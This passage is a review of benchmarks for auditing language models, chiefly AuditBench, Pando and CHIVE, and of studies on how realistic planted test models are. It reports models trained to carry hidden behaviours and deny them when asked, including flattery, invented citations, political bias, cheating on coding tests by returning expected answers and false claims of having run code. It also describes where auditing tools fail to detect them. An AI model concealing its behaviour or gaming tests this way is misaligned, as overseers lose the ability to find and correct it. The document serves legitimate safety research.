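The benchmark, released in February 2026, covers 14 behaviors, such as always flattering the user, inventing citations on AI safety topics, and subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. Every model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B playing a fictional assistant. The researchers planted each behavior by training some models on example conversations and others on synthetic documents that describe the assistant as having the behavior. They then trained the models not to admit the behavior when asked, using either a milder or a stronger method, which gives four models per behavior. Before this second round of training, the models trained on documents admitted the behavior on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. After the stronger version, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

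The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target model, and in most runs it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must name up to ten possible behaviors, and another language model checks whether any of them is right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each tool and target. Because the agent gets up to ten guesses, a success rate of 50% doesn't mean it could confidently identify the fault in half the cases.

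The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool is black-box and uses a second language model to write many varied openings, which the target model continues as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. The same techniques gave no benefit when the agent had to think of the openings itself, so most of the gain came from automating the search.

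The white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their value depended on the group of models:

- On models trained on documents, with the milder training against confession, average success rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%.
- On models trained on conversations, again with the milder training, it stayed at about 34%.
- On models with the stronger training, it fell by 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 for those trained on conversations.

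One white-box tool, steering models toward honesty, was harmful almost everywhere. It cut the agent's overall success rate to 22.3% because the steered models often falsely admitted to misconduct, and the agent pursued those leads.

Interpretability did help in some cases. One model is skeptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On the version trained on documents with the milder concealment, the agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAE features, which pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. It found it in 14 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two automated black-box tools. Another model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped with that one. The agent succeeded by having the model write the user's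 side of a conversation. The resulting text included users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent compared how the model treated them with how it treated other people.

*Pando* (2026), a later benchmark, criticizes such comparisons as unfair because auditing setups don't limit the number of black-box queries. In AuditBench, the output of tools doesn't count toward the agent's 25,000 tokens, so a tool that tries many prompts in one call can do a good deal of investigation without using up that limit.

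### When a tool finds evidence and the agent doesn't use it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by having a language model judge whether the tool's output contained information that would identify the behavior. Tools that did well on this test often failed to raise the agent's success rate, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. It never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without automation. In other cases the agent relied on a tool instead of a better strategy. When it could read summaries produced by Petri, an automated auditing program, it questioned the model about a third as often as without them, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

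The hardest step was turning a clue into a hypothesis. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. Its SAE features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a fairly direct hint. The agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for cheating. The connection would be obvious to someone who knew the answer, but the agent had to pick the feature out from a long list.

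A low score on AuditBench may reflect a weak investigating agent as much as a weak tool. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve, and acknowledge that more work on the tools could raise the scores. They had already put considerable effort into filtering the output of the SAEs and activation oracles, which was too long and noisy for the agent to use directly. Barez and colleagues describe later work in which activation oracles gave investigating agents no clear gains.

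A newer tool avoids part of the problem by giving the agent a plain description. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known behaviors, then trained one small add-on that makes such models describe what they have learned. On AuditBench, the agent with this add-on succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The comparison figures come from an earlier version of AuditBench's results, so the add-on's lead over the 58.0% in the revised paper is uncertain. The add-on may also do less well on a real fault. Models described two behaviors in 22–26% of answers when the behaviors were new, but in only 8–10% when the behaviors had been in the model before the add-on's training began.

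### Whether planted faults are too easy to find

The main objection to all these benchmarks is that researchers usually plant a behavior by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which may leave traces that a natural fault wouldn't. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters. They used small models, with about a billion parameters, and three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations.

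The researchers planted each quirk in seven ways. In six, they trained a finished model further on example conversations, synthetic documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh was more realistic. They reran a late stage of the original training of one of the models, OLMo, with the quirk worked into some of the data, which was possible because OLMo's maker has published its training data. They adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often. AuditBench has no such control, so one of its models may be easier to audit simply because it misbehaves more.

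Tool success still varied widely. In every comparison, activation oracles and steering had their lowest or second-lowest score on the more realistic version, but the logit lens did not always follow this pattern. The rankings of the training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and sometimes the base model. Earlier work had recommended mixing in unrelated data to make quirks harder to read, but this did not work reliably. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data substantially lowered accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four.

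The largest drop came from distillation, in which a fresh model learns the quirk from another model's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in the distilled ones, though both sets of models showed it about equally often. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the quirk is easy to identify in the original models partly because their training text is stylistically unnatural. A distilled model is trained only on another model's ordinary-sounding answers, so it doesn't pick up traces of that style.

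They also found that the best results generally depended on comparing a model with a version that lacked the quirk, much as the two most successful entries in the 2024 competition had done. Their models are small and the quirks harmless, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger systems. But the result makes any benchmark built with one training method hard to trust. They recommend testing tools on models made in several ways, including distilled ones, and reporting how strongly each model shows its behavior. AuditBench needs such checks too. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested an auditing method on seven of AuditBench's smaller models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. They chose the seven by first screening for how clearly each model showed its hidden behavior.

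Wang, Bau and Wallace (October 2026) proposed three criteria for a good test model in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. It should show the planted behavior when the trigger is present and not otherwise. It should keep the original model's general knowledge and ability to hold a conversation. It should also look natural, meaning that a judge can't easily tell its written reasoning from the original model's, and its activations don't directly reveal what the researchers trained it to do.

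Many existing test models are unrealistic. Wang and colleagues compared two of Szablewski's cake models that showed the planted quirk equally often, and found that one repeated itself in ordinary conversation. Across 19 models from that collection, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76), so a more realistic model isn't always harder to interpret. In a new set of medical models with planted demographic biases, the direction of the relationship depended on the bias. These correlations don't establish that preserving a model's abilities makes a tool work better or worse.

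Wang and colleagues also offer a cheap repair, which is to average the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained

The planted behavior is at full strength when q = 1 and absent when q = 0. For one model with an age bias, lowering q to 0.8 restored medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning without weakening the bias. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak for the model to be useful as a test.

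*Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether uplift on planted behaviors carries over to natural ones. One alternative is to test tools on natural faults that someone has already found. A large search over prompts had found cases in which the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claims to have run code, but none in which it lashes out at users or recommends hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model briefly on blatant examples of each behavior, updating only a small share of the trainable weights, to see which it would pick up most easily. With 5% of those weights, it reached 64% of the full-training score for false claims about code and 0% for the other two. The method picked out the known fault, but it can only test for behaviors an investigator already suspects. Kane and colleagues also did not compare the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

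## Tests of whether a tool helps predict what a model will do

Casper's list of useful tasks also included predicting how a model will behave on inputs nobody has tried. Someone who understands why a bank's model refused a loan should be able to tell whether it would still refuse if the applicant earned more. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs. They distinguish forward simulation, in which people predict the model's answer to a new input, from counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input, the model's answer and an explanation, then predict the answer to an edited version of the input.

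People can learn a lot about a model from examples alone, so a fair test compares people who see explanations with people who see only the same inputs and outputs. Hase and Bansal had 32 trained undergraduates predict a model's answers before and after seeing explanations. Before seeing them, the students were right 63% of the time on movie reviews and 71% on income data. Without this baseline, the researchers might have credited the explanations for accuracy the students already had.

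Only two of the five methods clearly helped in any comparison. LIME, which uses a simple linear formula to approximate the model near one input, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. A method that compares each input with a typical example raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points, with a similar margin. Hase and Bansal reported 20 comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one significant result. The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help them.

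*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied counterfactual simulation to language models' explanations of their own answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) kept the before-and-after design, in which the same predictor answers first without the explanation and then with it.

### Pando

If prompting a language model reveals its real reason for an answer, a tool that recovers the same reason from the model's activations adds no information. An apparent gain from a white-box tool may therefore come from information that prompting could also have revealed. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University call this problem the elicitation confounder in *Pando*, a benchmark from April 2026.

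To control for this, they fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying cars, watching films or flagging policy violations. Each input has ten fields. For a car, five fields have two possible values, such as a brand that is either Toyota or BMW, and five are numbers, such as the price. Each model learned a randomly generated decision tree that used one to four of the fields. A two-field tree might first check whether the car is new, then apply one price limit to new cars and another to used ones.

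A third of the models learned to give the true reason after each decision. Another third learned to give a confident but false reason, based on fields that the real rule ignores. The rest learned only to answer yes or no.

For every method, GPT-5.1 gets the same ten random inputs with the model's answers, usually along with the output of one tool run on those inputs. It proposes a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 new inputs. For a black-box comparison, the researchers start the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because", let the model finish it, and give GPT-5.1 the completed reply.

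The researchers also proved a limit on how much a white-box tool can help. Let A be the best accuracy anyone could reach using the examples and the model's own explanation, and A_tool the best accuracy with the tool's output as well. Then

0 ≤ A_tool − A ≤ √(I/2)

I is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's answer to a new input, beyond what the examples, the explanation and the input itself already provide. It is measured in nats, and the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries about 0.69 nats. A tool that adds no information can't raise the best possible accuracy, and one that adds 0.02 nats can raise it by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

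The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always picks the likelier answer. A tool can help only by changing the probability of "yes", and accuracy can't rise by more than the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits the average change to √(I/2).

The bound applies to an ideal predictor, though. A real agent may miss something the ten examples imply, and a tool could help it just by pointing that out.

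These are the percentages of new decisions that the agent predicted correctly, with margins of error of about 2 points:

| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
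| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models had learned to explain themselves truthfully, reading the explanation was the best method. When explanations were absent or misleading, the two gradient-based methods gained roughly 3 to 5 points over the examples alone. These methods measure how strongly each input word affects the choice between yes and no. RelP (relevance patching) is a refined version. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any group.

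Some of the gradient methods' advantage may come from helping GPT-5.1 make better use of the examples. Without using the model's internals, a simple program did about as well as the plain gradient, scoring 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups. The program treated the rule as a decision tree, collected trees that fitted the ten examples and took a majority vote. But RelP was better at identifying the fields in the rule. On a score that penalizes both missed and wrong fields, it reached 78% on models without explanations, compared with 68% for the tree program and 62% for the agent with examples alone.

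Finding the right fields doesn't always lead to good predictions, because the agent also needs the thresholds. With four-field trees, RelP's lead on the field score grew to 23 points, but every language-model agent's accuracy was between 56% and 61%.

The Pando researchers think most of the tools failed because they track what a model represents, not what decides its output. To test this, they compared the scores each tool gave five fields across 80 car models. Whether a field was in the model's rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores. For the logit lens, it explained only 2%, while the identity of the field explained 47%. So the logit lens tended to favor the same fields whether or not a model used them to decide.

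The researchers also had an AI coding agent try 78 variants of the method over about 25 hours. The agent found no new source of useful information, and its best variant beat RelP by only 1–2 points.

One of the researchers said that AuditBench gave tools unequal budgets. For example, it ran Petri at length but supplied SAE results for only a fixed set of 50 prompts. The researcher conceded that this may be justified in practice, since an auditor choosing between tools may only care which finds more. But such a comparison can't show whether reading activations reveals anything beyond what the same prompts reveal on their own.

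Pando is limited by its small model and by inputs in which each field appears plainly, which suits methods that score individual words. The researchers acknowledge that real behavior may depend on less obvious features, and that a real investigator could choose what to ask instead of receiving ten random examples. They argue that failure in such a simple setting is a bad sign for harder audits. That is reasonable, but the SAEs were trained on the original Gemma model, so they may have lacked features for the rules that fine-tuning added.

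Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 of the models and found that trees of the same depth can differ greatly in difficulty, because in some of them a single field nearly determines the answer. Agents tended to be more accurate when the best one-field rule fitted a model's decisions more closely (the rank correlation was 0.61 for agents using gradients). This affects comparisons between models more than comparisons between tools, since every tool was tested on the same models.

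### CHIVE

*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), by researchers working with Anthropic, tests tools on behaviors that nobody had planted. Its pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behavior in the responses and then makes roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. Another model measures how often the behavior occurs after each edit.

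In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. For randomNum(10, 2), the multiplication and rounding give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result ranges from 2 to 11, but Gemma answered 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The investigator concluded that Gemma was relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

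The researchers turn each investigation into up to four claims that a particular edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard those in between. For example, renaming the parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The gap between the thresholds reduces mislabeling due to noise. With 30 responses before an edit and 30 after, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points. The false claims are also plausible, because the investigator had thought those edits worth trying.

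A predictor then reads the conversation and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the tool versions, it can also make up to five calls to one tool. The three tools were activation oracles, SAEs and natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words. The researchers scored predictors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

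| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved predictions, and two of them made Gemini's substantially worse. The tools also didn't help Opus predict the behavior of a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Changing the number of tool calls didn't help, nor did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the prompts and settings.

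The tools did change Opus's predictions, sometimes for the better. In one case, Gemma had explained an odd piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimizations, but it was an artifact left by a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimizations and never mentioned the decompiler. From this, Opus correctly inferred that Gemma had memorized the explanation and would still give it if the surrounding code were removed.

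In another case, Gemma was asked about streamers' goals and looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen xqc because he was famous, and wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

The researchers looked for a reason in the autoencoder's output for 479 true claims. For only three of them (0.6%), the output included an explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behavior. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could infer from the conversation. The output usually described both the feature and the behavior, so Opus had to guess whether they were connected. This resembles Pando's finding that most tools track what a model represents, although the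 two studies used different models and mostly different tools.

CHIVE only allows tools that read activations, because editing the prompt would run the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess, and changing the activations would come close to that. The results therefore don't apply to steering or other interventions. CHIVE also didn't test gradients, the only kind of method that helped in Pando. A gradient estimates the effect of a small change to the input, so it is not obvious whether using one counts as only reading the model.

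A more basic limitation is that nobody needs a tool for this task, since anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. The researchers defend the task as a proxy for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test but didn't say so. They argue that a tool's failure on questions with known answers should lower confidence in its other results. The argument has some force, but CHIVE selects behaviors with a clear cause in the prompt, which the predictor can read without a tool. A tool might add more when the cause is hidden.

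Defenders of these tools often say that their main use is to suggest hypotheses, not to choose between them. CHIVE checked four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. It described each behavior to two older Claude models and asked for likely causes. In every case, each model named the published cause within its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. However, the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, and four cases are too few to be conclusive.

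The researchers also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behavior. Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model improved greatly, to about the level of Opus reading the same conversations. But Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen3-8B's behavior just as well as Qwen3-8B did, and the reverse was also true. The training apparently taught the models how the target tends to behave, without giving them special access to their own workings.

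### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, announced in July 2026, that applies the prediction test to harder problems. Entrants build a system that receives an olympiad mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change, such as adding typos or irrelevant information. The system must predict whether the model would still solve most of the changed versions. In one of the organizers' examples, a model's success rate fell from 60% to 20% after they renamed the problem's variables or entities.

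The planned test set has 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, which gives about 240 cases. In early trials on one model, a simple classifier that read the model's activations reached up to 58% accuracy, and one based on the model's confidence while reasoning reached up to 69%. Guessing would give 50%. Entrants may use black-box statistics as well as the models' internals, so a winning system won't necessarily show that interpretability helps.

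NeurIPS (2026) included the challenge in its competition program. The organizers planned to publish the final leaderboard on December 1 and hold a workshop on December 11 or 12, but no results appear to be public as of December 5.
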